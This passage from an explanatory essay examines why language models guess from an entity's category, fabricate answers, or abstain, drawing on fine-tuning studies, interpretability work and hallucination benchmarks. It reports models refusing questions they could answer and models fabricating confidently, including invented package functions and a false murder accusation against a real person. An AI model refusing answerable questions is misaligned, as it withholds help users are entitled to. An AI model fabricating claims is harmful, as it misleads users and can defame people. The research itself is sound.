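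In a controlled experiment, Mun and colleagues trained a model with 68 million parameters on children's stories that included two invented categories, one poor and one fast. When the stories only repeated the general rule, the model scored the plain statement at least as high as the irrelevant variants 90% of the time, but a strengthening context raised the score only 3% of the time. With stories that explained when the feature applied, the strengthening context raised the score 62% of the time, but the plain statement matched or beat the irrelevant variants only 35% of the time. Stories containing only exceptions nearly erased the rule, reducing the plain statement's rate to 17%. A mixture of all the types did best overall, though its pass rate of 51% was only four points above that of plain repetition. So a model can learn a rule too rigidly because of how the text is worded, even when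 the text contains nothing false.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example questions and answers, some of which contain facts it has not learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of these new facts. They first sorted questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2 answered them correctly. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and each time recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

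The model never gave the right answer to 36% of the questions. For another 17%, the right answer appeared among its samples but was never its top answer. For example, when asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, the model gave top answers that included "film director" and "actor", while the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only in the samples. The model could have a faint memory of the fact but favor more typical answers. It could also have guessed correctly by chance, since journalism is a common profession and the model had 160 samples in which to guess it.

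During fine-tuning, the model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about familiar ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on new test questions fell, roughly according to

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the shares of the fine-tuning set made up of known and unknown facts that the model now answers correctly. With a set that is half known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%. If it goes on to learn the other half, it falls to 36.4%. Stopping early or removing the unfamiliar facts avoided most of the damage.

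One explanation is that fine-tuning a model on new facts teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for a different explanation. In one experiment, the model's accuracy on facts it had known well dropped by about 15 points as it learned new ones. They then taught it invented facts about entities named with either realistic names or random strings. With realistic names, the model forgot more as the number of new facts grew, but with random strings it forgot almost nothing, even after a million facts. If the model were only learning to answer whether or not it knew, the type of name should have made no difference.

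The new facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar entities. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Statisticians who borrow strength also use evidence about one member of a category to adjust their estimates for others, but here the model already had good evidence about the others. The biography experiments by Zucchet and colleagues suggest the same cause. When they fine-tuned models on new people, knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps while the attention patterns stayed stable, so the damage was probably to the stored facts.

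Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of old knowledge from 15 points to about two by penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old knowledge, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

The guess itself can also come from fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If most of those answers were "actor", the model would presumably answer "actor" when asked the occupation of someone it didn't recognize, whatever the pretraining text suggested about the person's name.

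Accuracy also depends on which familiar facts are used for fine-tuning. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, fine-tuning PaLM 2 on facts it got right only some of the time gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. The two versions did equally well on test questions that PaLM 2 had always answered correctly. The difference came mainly from questions it had answered correctly only some of the time, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Fine-tuning on partly known facts apparently made the model more likely to use such knowledge when answering.

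## Can a model tell that its evidence is thin?

The river formula takes the reliability of the report as an input. A geographer usually has some idea how reliable a report is, because surveys come with error estimates and a traveller's guess is recognizable as one. A language model has only the trace that a few mentions left in its parameters, with no error estimate attached. It needs some internal sign of how good its evidence is to weight that trace correctly, or to abstain when there is no trace.

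Researchers have found such a sign in several models. It responds mainly to whether the model recognises a name, so it is much cruder than the weight w, and models often answer despite it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, out of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate entities a model knows from entities it doesn't. They worked with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

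The researchers first asked each model for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other for all four types of entity. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another responds to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

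To see whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time, and blocking it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. All these features came from Gemma before post-training, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to an existing representation of familiarity.

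Some parts of the network, called attention heads, copy an entity's attributes from its name to the place where the model produces the answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. The feature therefore acts a bit like a low value of w, since it makes the model draw less on what it has stored about the individual entity. If the feature also responded to a rare entity whose birthplace the model had stored, it would cause over-shrinkage.

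It is unclear whether this happens, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right. These probably include many entities about which the model has a little evidence, and those are the cases that matter most. The right weight rises gradually with the evidence, but an experiment on the two extremes can't show whether the feature does too. They also acknowledge that a model can guess attributes. An obscure town with an Italian name could count as known if the model guessed two of its attributes from the name.

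### A refusal that familiar names switch off

A 2025 article by Anthropic researchers in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it had no record of a sports figure with that name.

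The researchers traced which features led to each answer. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, is active by default whenever a name appears, and it strengthens the first. The name "Michael Jordan" activates features for known entities, which suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-entity features in the question about Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

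This is only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect.

A familiar name can also keep the model from declining when it should. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. This was a category guess, since both he and the paper are famous in deep learning. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined. Several known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them enough made the model decline for him too.

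The example shows that recognition doesn't measure what shrinkage requires. The right weight depends on the evidence for the particular attribute, which can be thin even when the name occurs often. A feature that responds to a composer's name is equally active whether the question is about his most famous opera or his birthplace. If this is right, the riskiest entities would be those famous enough for the model to recognise but too obscure for it to have learned much about them.

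Recognition also doesn't depend on whether the stored fact is true. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes tests in several languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its recognition features worked on this false fact too.

### Concepts that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when they should, using more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names into new ones, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and kept only those that never occur in Dolma, a published collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of training text. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. They counted any response other than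 an abstention as a hallucination.

For the invented entities, some of the hallucination rates were:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

In the third row, GPT-OSS almost always denied that the entity existed when asked directly, but usually gave a location when the question assumed it existed. The model had the information it needed to abstain but did not use it. Larger models did not reliably abstain more often. Among the Qwen 3 models, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 16% of the "where" questions about entities, and the 32-billion-parameter model answered 43%.

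Some of these answers are sensible guesses from the name. A festival called Melbourne Screams would probably be in Melbourne if it existed, and the same guess would usually be right for a rare but real festival. A high score on PhantomBench can therefore reflect a model's tendency to guess from the category as well as a failure to detect that it lacks information.

Jung and Gonen also asked models about real concepts, some common (at least 500 occurrences in Dolma) and some rare (at most 15). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated more strongly with rates for rare concepts (0.755) than with rates for common ones (0.322). This suggests that models treat something they have seen a few times much like something they have never seen. If those few mentions contained the answer, the models would be giving too little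 weight to direct evidence.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. It means that the models and questions with many abstentions on invented concepts also had many on rare ones, and it would be just as high if models abstained exactly half as often on the rare ones. Some models are also generally cautious, and those that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on common ones too. The comparison doesn't measure whether answers about rare concepts were right. None of the entities were people, and the newest commercial models tested were versions of Gemini 2.5.

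An abstention can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 11 included a false claim about something related.

### Names that look right

An invented name can seem familiar because it is built like other names in its category. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open models to write code that could not be written as requested, in some cases because the request named a software package that doesn't exist. The models handled misspelled names of real packages correctly 86% of the time, but when the request used a well-formed invented name, they made up the package's functions 94% of the time. Sixteen of the 17 models did so for "dotenv-vault-lite", and the largest of those 16 also added installation instructions and a security tip.

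Models therefore seem much better at spotting an altered version of a name they know than at recognizing that a name is unfamiliar, though the first task was also easier because silently correcting the spelling counted as a success. When asked about invented software, the smallest models fabricated an answer to 88% of requests and the largest to 61%. On tasks that are impossible for mathematical or logical reasons, the rate fell further, from 84% to 32%. A model can work out from general principles that such a task is impossible, but not that nobody ever published a package called dotenv-vault-lite.

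Results are more encouraging for people's names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, published in November 2026, researchers changed the names of 995 public figures by a single edit each to create near misses. For each figure, they also invented an unrelated name that matched the person's region and gender. They asked three models whether they knew a real person with exactly the given name, and told them not to guess. If the name closely resembled that of someone they knew, the models were to give that person's name separately.

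| Model | Recognised the real figure | Matched the near miss to the right figure | Claimed to know the invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 66.0% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 95.3% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 79.2% | 14.5% |

The models were right to point out the resemblance because the question asked for it, so the middle column does not measure mistaken identity. The last column comes closer to measuring false recognition, but it may overstate the problem. The researchers removed invented names that belonged to well-documented people, but some of the remaining names may belong to less prominent real people.

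A separate test measured whether near misses cause errors. The models had to label the occupation of a person in a short text that gave no hint of it, so the right response was that they couldn't tell. With a public figure's exact name, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the remembered occupation 17% of the time. With a near miss, it supplied remembered details about 1% of the time, and with invented names it never did. The other two models never did this for any of the names. When the prompt promised a bonus for specific labels, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate for famous names rose from 17% to 29%.

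These public figures were among the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia, so the test compares famous people with people who don't exist. It included no one in between, such as a real person with three mentions in the training text.

### Signals that mix the category with the individual

Users and developers can use several signals to judge how far to trust an answer. Most of these signals estimate the chance that the answer is right, but shrinkage also requires knowing where that confidence comes from.

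A well-calibrated model can be equally confident that two men were born in Italy, the first because it has read his birthplace several times and the second only because of his name. When it relies on the name alone, it will be just as confident, and wrong, about every man with such a name who was born elsewhere.

The simplest signal is the probability that a model gives to its answer, but this single number combines what is typical of the category with what the model knows about the individual. It can also be misleadingly low when the same answer can be written in several ways, such as "Florence" and "Firenze".

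Another popular check is to ask a question several times and see whether the answers agree. This works well for facts without a pattern. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday will usually give a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai. But a strong category prior produces consistent answers too.

*HACK* (2025) uses repeated answers to separate missing knowledge from other causes of error. It takes the model's most probable answer and five random samples at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that favours likely answers, and counts how many are correct. The models it tested gave no correct answers to about 30% of questions in one well-known trivia set and about 62% in another set. *HACK* reasonably classifies these cases as missing knowledge.

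The trouble lies at the other end of the scale. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. Take the earlier figures for men with Italian names, with 80% born in Italy, 7% in the United States, 5% in Argentina and, say, 1% in each of eight other countries. Squaring raises Italy's share to

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.07² + 0.05² + 8 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.987

The probability that all five samples are "Italy" is 0.987⁵, or about 94%, and the most probable answer is always "Italy". So for about 94% of the men who were born there, the model would give six correct answers out of six with no information about them. Without the lower temperature, all five samples would be "Italy" only a third of the time.

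Rewording the question would not remove the problem. Saynova and colleagues found that some answers about people who did not exist stayed near the top across several wordings because the people's names suggested those answers.

Asking the model whether it knows the entity is at least a question about the individual, and PhantomBench's results suggest that it can reveal ignorance that a question about an attribute does not. But models vary a lot in how honestly or accurately they answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities. Even if a model does know the entity, it may not know the attribute in question.

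Internal features that track recognition have the same limitation, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that is active after the model has read the whole question and that predicts whether its answer will be wrong. The best one in an early Gemma chat model is also active on news reports that say police did not disclose a man's condition. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it ranks them correctly about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. They selected the feature by comparing right and wrong answers, and a lucky category guess counts as right, so the feature may partly measure how guessable the answer is.

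Jesson and colleagues suggest a more elaborate check for tasks in which the prompt contains a few examples. The model generates more examples of the same kind, and the method tests whether the original answer still looks likely given them. If the evidence is thin, the generated examples are inconsistent with one another and the answer often no longer fits. This helps with questions that have several acceptable answers, because the method does not treat variety alone as a sign of ignorance. In simulations, the estimated error rates were accurate with few examples but became too low as the number grew. The method has not been tested on facts learned in training. For a man with an Italian name, the generated details would mostly be Italian, so a guess based on his category would probably pass this check too.

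Comparing a real man with invented people who have similar names could separate the two sources of confidence better than any single reading. The comparison also helps to tell over-shrinkage from failed recall. If the model gives Italy 80% for the invented people and 99% for the real man, the odds rise about 25-fold, from 4 to 99, and the increase measures what the model has learned about him. *When the Text Is Silent* uses a similar subtraction, comparing each famous name with an invented one. The result depends on which names count as similar, so the choice of reference class matters here too.

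### Training models to decline

Refusals come mainly from post-training. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the developers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 trained their models on examples of refusals. A simple method is to ask a model questions with known answers, then train it to answer the ones it got right and decline the ones it got wrong.

Category guesses undermine this recipe. A model with no information about any of the men with Italian names still gets 80% of their birthplaces right by guessing "Italy". The recipe then rewards "Italy" for those men and "I don't know" for the other 20%, but the model can't tell the two groups apart, so it would probably learn to answer "Italy" every time. Nearly all its guesses about birthdays are wrong, so the recipe teaches it to decline those questions.

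Models with similar knowledge can hallucinate at very different rates if one abstains more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of entities correctly. But Llama hallucinated on about 30% of entities and Gemma on about 59%, because Llama declined nearly a third of the questions and Gemma hardly any. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which *KGHaluBench* describes as too many to be useful.

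A fairer comparison gives the same model the same questions with and without the option to abstain. *FinCutBench* (2026) did this with 1,800 four-option questions about finance from January to September 2026, a period that tests where a model's knowledge ends. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose an option, it was right 41.7% of the time. When it could say "I don't know", it did so on 87.4% of the questions and was right on 75.6% of those it answered. Wrong answers fell from 58% of all questions to 3%, but right answers also fell, from 41.7% to 9.5%.

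Many of those lost right answers were lucky guesses, since random choice gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the model did equally well in both conditions on the questions it chose to answer, it got about 37% of the declined ones right when forced to choose, 12 points better than chance. If it knew some of these answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew about 16% of them, or 14% of all the questions. On this estimate, the questions it declined despite knowing the answer outnumber those it answered correctly. But it could also have beaten chance by ruling out implausible options, which is closer to guessing from the category than to knowing the answer.

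The most recent figures come from a test of recall without search. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, whose score penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the prompt tells the model to say when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". One question asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase.

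The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. On the current version, from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, although Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 despite having the highest accuracy. The published scores imply roughly these results:

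| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Share of failures that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude gives nine more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini may have abstained on some questions it could have answered, and some of Claude's right answers may be guesses, but we can't determine either from the scores. A forced-choice run like the one in *FinCutBench* would help.

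The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread on its own. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, a model with only about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly everything. Developers can measure their own hallucination rates differently, and the reported figures can change quickly. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it cut the model's reported rate from 4.2% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance.

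The gains on AA-Omniscience may not carry over to guesses based on an entity's category. No year is typical enough to be a safe guess for when a philosopher coined a phrase, just as no date is for a person's birthday. A model can learn to decline such questions when no answer is much more probable than the rest. But for the birthplace of a man with an Italian name, one answer is, and the scoring rule encourages the model to give it whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

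## When should a model answer from the category, look the fact up, or abstain?

A test that penalized wrong answers more heavily than AA-Omniscience does would reward only safer guesses. Whether a model should answer "Italy" for a man with an Italian name therefore depends partly on how bad a wrong answer would be. It also depends on things a score doesn't measure, such as whether the question is about a river or a person.

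### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to 1. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain otherwise.

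Take a category in which 60% of members have the value X, and a model that knows nothing else about the individual. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so answering X earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Expected scores for three kinds of guess are:

| Guess | Chance of being right | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
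|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random birthday | 0.3% | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| The 60% value | 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| "Italy" for an Italian name | 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |

With no penalty (t = 0), even a random birthday has a higher expected score than silence.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, and developed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine could reject a smudged character and leave it for a person to read. Chow showed that it should reject a character when the probability of the most likely reading falls below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

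### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models hallucinate partly because most tests penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. A developer who chooses the model with the best score on such tests will tend to choose one that guesses.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on the SimpleQA test. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

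"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t. The paper recommends that developers add this to mainstream tests, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside them. India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers similarly. An equivalent scheme is easier to explain. It gives one point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns three quarters of a point, a guess is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

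Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on SimpleQA with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. When the prompt specified a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. When the prompt specified no penalty, a different safeguard, which picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, helped slightly.

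All four models scored below zero without the safeguard when the penalties were 3 and 9 points, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The right threshold also depends on how much harm an error would do. Inventing the load limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. A test could set a different penalty for each kind of question, but its designers would have to agree on how bad each error is.

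It was also unclear whether one model could learn to follow any threshold. Wu and colleagues had earlier trained a model with randomly chosen thresholds, but its error rate hardly changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training method. In this kind of training, the model answers each question several times, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. The usual method also divides each score's distance from that average by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones then count as +1 and the wrong ones as −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was one point or nine. The size of the penalty affects training only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were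 rare.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties did not dominate training. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model increased its abstentions from about 19% of questions to about 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still nine points short of the 0.9 target. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concludes that training can improve calibration, and that a model of this size can be as well calibrated as much larger ones.

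Even a well-calibrated model, however, may be unable to separate its wrong answers from its right ones, so abstaining can remove both. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. It had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce that rate to 5%. The simulated model was fairly poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, near the bottom of the range they found for real models. A model at the top of that range would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers.

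A confidence threshold of 0.75 would stop a model from inventing birthdays, but the model should still answer "Italy" for every man with an Italian name, because that answer is right 80% of the time. As in the Clemente problem, all its errors would be about men born elsewhere.

### A river's length and a man's criminal record

The statistics of borrowing strength, or using data on similar cases to estimate one case, suggest that a guess from the category is defensible when the category is relevant and the total error across cases matters more than the error in each one. The answer should also include its uncertainty and be clearly labeled as an estimate.

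An obscure river can meet all these conditions. In the earlier example, rivers in the region average 100 km in length, with a standard deviation of 40 km. If a hydrologist needs the combined length of 50 unmeasured rivers there, the estimate is 5,000 km. If the rivers' lengths vary independently, the typical error is 40 × √50, or about 283 km, which is less than 6% of the total. The typical error for one river is 40% of the average length, but someone asking about just one can still use the answer "probably 60 to 140 km, judging by other rivers in the region".

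Suppose somebody asks whether a particular man has a criminal record, and the model knows only his age and home town. If, hypothetically, 10% of such men have one, the answer "no" would be right 90% of the time, well above a threshold of 0.75. But the choice of reference class is doubtful, since the rate might be different for men with his occupation or on his street. The errors also don't cancel out, because wrongly clearing one man does not make up for wrongly accusing another.

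Reporting the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. "There is a 10% chance that this man has a criminal record" could accurately summarize the category and still lose him a job. Adding that the figure is typical of men like him would only make it clearer that it isn't based on anything he did. If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good, the model should say "yes" only when the probability of a record exceeds 99%, and no ordinary category could make it that high. The model should consult court records or decline to answer.

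Models have made accusations like this. In a 2025 complaint, the privacy organisation noyb reported that ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, that he had murdered two of his sons. The story was false, but it included his real home town. Murder is not typical of Norwegian fathers, but it may be less unusual among private citizens named in the news, since crime is one of the main reasons they appear there. Nobody has shown that this caused the error.

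### Using a model's general knowledge as a prior

Statisticians have begun to ask language models for priors, which makes it possible to measure how useful a model's general knowledge is. For example, a statistician who wants to predict house prices from floor area, age and other features may have only 20 sales as direct evidence. She can ask a language model to guess each feature's effect, use the guesses as a prior, and then correct them with the sales data.

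*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One dataset covered New York house sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the models to have memorised. With 20 sales, Gemini's prior reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method, which shrinks every effect toward zero. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100, as it should when direct evidence accumulates.

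Results on other data were mixed. Across 18 further problems, again with 20 cases each, the model's guesses clearly helped on six, by 1.7 to 7.4%, and made little difference on eight. They increased the error on the other four by 8.8 to 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data whose descriptions did not match how the data was generated. The model presumably filled in what was typical of the thing described, which was the wrong reference class.

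In the simplest case, where the features are unrelated to one another, Zou and Liu show that a prior improves the estimate of an effect if

δ² ≤ 2τ² + σ²/n

Here δ is the gap between the model's guess and the truth, τ² is the variance of the prior, and σ²/n is the noise in an estimate from n cases. The same condition applies to a county whose poverty rate differs from the predicted rate. A poor guess does the most damage when the prior is narrow, meaning the model is confident in its guess.

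The models' confidence was poorly calibrated. Depending on the dataset, their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true effects. Zou and Liu therefore tried using the data to set how much weight the guesses got, as in empirical Bayes. On a test with randomly chosen true effects, which no model could have guessed, this cut the harm to about a quarter of what it had been, but it also slightly lowered accuracy on three datasets where the guesses were good.

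Asking a model repeatedly did not help. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question and the two companies' models, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. Suppose each of 20 estimates of a river's length has a typical error of 40 km, and the errors have a correlation of 0.95. The typical error of their average is then

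40 × √(0.95 + 0.05/20) ≈ 39 km

If the errors were independent, it would be only 9 km. Assuming independence would therefore make the average seem more than four times as precise as it is, like counting sixteen copies of one traveller's guess as sixteen separate reports.

Much of the shared error in this study came from misinterpreting the numbers. The models tended to report how strongly each feature was related to the outcome on its own, instead of its effect with the other features held constant. Most of the tests used only the smaller Gemini model, so leading models might do better.

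An earlier study, *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the problem of rare entities. The researchers asked several models for the typical December temperature and rainfall in 25 large and small cities, then counted how many days of real weather data a simple statistical method needed to predict better than the models. In many cases two days, the minimum, was enough. The models did slightly better on large cities, as one would expect if their training data included more about them.

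Selby and colleagues also had models fill gaps in data tables, using the other values in the same row. Most did worse than a method that ignored the row and inserted the column's average or most common value. The models were versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are now very dated. Still, where data on the category are available, a model's estimate of what is typical may be a poor substitute.

### A range, a coarser answer or a label

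A model that isn't sure enough to give an exact answer can often give a less specific one. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. They suggest that a model should give the most useful response that meets the required level of confidence.

For the man with the Italian name, the model can answer "Italy" at a threshold of 0.75. At 0.9 it needs a broader answer, such as "Italy, the United States or Argentina", which has a 92% chance of being right on the invented figures. For a birthday, naming a season instead of a date raises the chance of a lucky guess from 1 in 365 to about 1 in 4. That is still too low for most purposes, so the model needs some direct evidence even to name a season.

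For a number, the natural choice is a range. These are 90% ranges for the obscure river, depending on the evidence:

| Evidence | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Region only | 100 km | 34 to 166 km |
| Region and a traveller's guess of 180 km | 116 km | 57 to 175 km |
| Region and a survey result of 180 km | 164 km | 135 to 193 km |

A range can be too wide to be useful, though. "Between 1 and 7,000 km" is true of almost any river, so a test that accepted ranges would have to take off points for wider ranges.

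A model can also hedge. Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations, so that a model could offer an uncertain answer as a hypothesis. If it has 60% confidence in a set of answers, abstaining would lose the 60% that are right, whereas hedging keeps them and warns the reader that some may be wrong. The hedge should match the model's uncertainty about each answer, because hedging every answer equally would not help the reader choose which ones to check. They respond to the objection that people prefer decisive answers by saying that a hedge can be confined to the doubtful detail, such as one date in a biography.

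Changing the definition does not make the errors less frequent, and readers may ignore the hedges. A percentage also doesn't show where the confidence comes from. A genealogist who already knows that a man's name is Italian learns nothing from "probably Italy, 80%", but could easily mistake it for independent confirmation. Saying "I have no record of his birthplace, but most people with this name were born in Italy" prevents that mistake. It also lets a reader who knows that he grew up in Buenos Aires discount the guess.

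To produce such a label, a model has to separate what it has learned about the man from what it has learned about his category, and the usual confidence signals mix the two. Yona and colleagues list identifying the source of uncertainty as an unsolved problem. They also warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a prompt contains a rare name, regardless of what information it has about the entity. The label would then be wrong for rare entities about which the model has good evidence.

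### Looking the fact up

A search can supply the direct evidence that training did not. Whether it is worth the time and money depends on how often it finds the right page and how harmful errors would be.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a search finds a page with an apparent answer 70% of the time, and that such answers are right 95% of the time. When the search finds nothing, the model abstains or falls back on its category guess, which is right 60% of the time. With t = 0.75, the search raises the expected score from 0 to 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.56. With t = 0.5, where the category guess was already worth 0.2, the score rises to 0.69. But suppose many pages are about somebody else with the same name, so that only 70% of the answers found are right. The search still helps at t = 0.5, because 70% is better than 60%, but at t = 0.75 answering from those pages is worse than abstaining.

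Experiments have found both outcomes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, gave GPT-3.5 passages from Wikipedia to help it answer the questions in PopQA. They compared three search methods. BM25 looks for matching words, while Contriever compares numerical representations of meaning. RPDR is a version of Contriever with extra training on questions about rare entities. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

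| Search method | Rare entities | Medium | Frequent entities |
|---|---|---|---|
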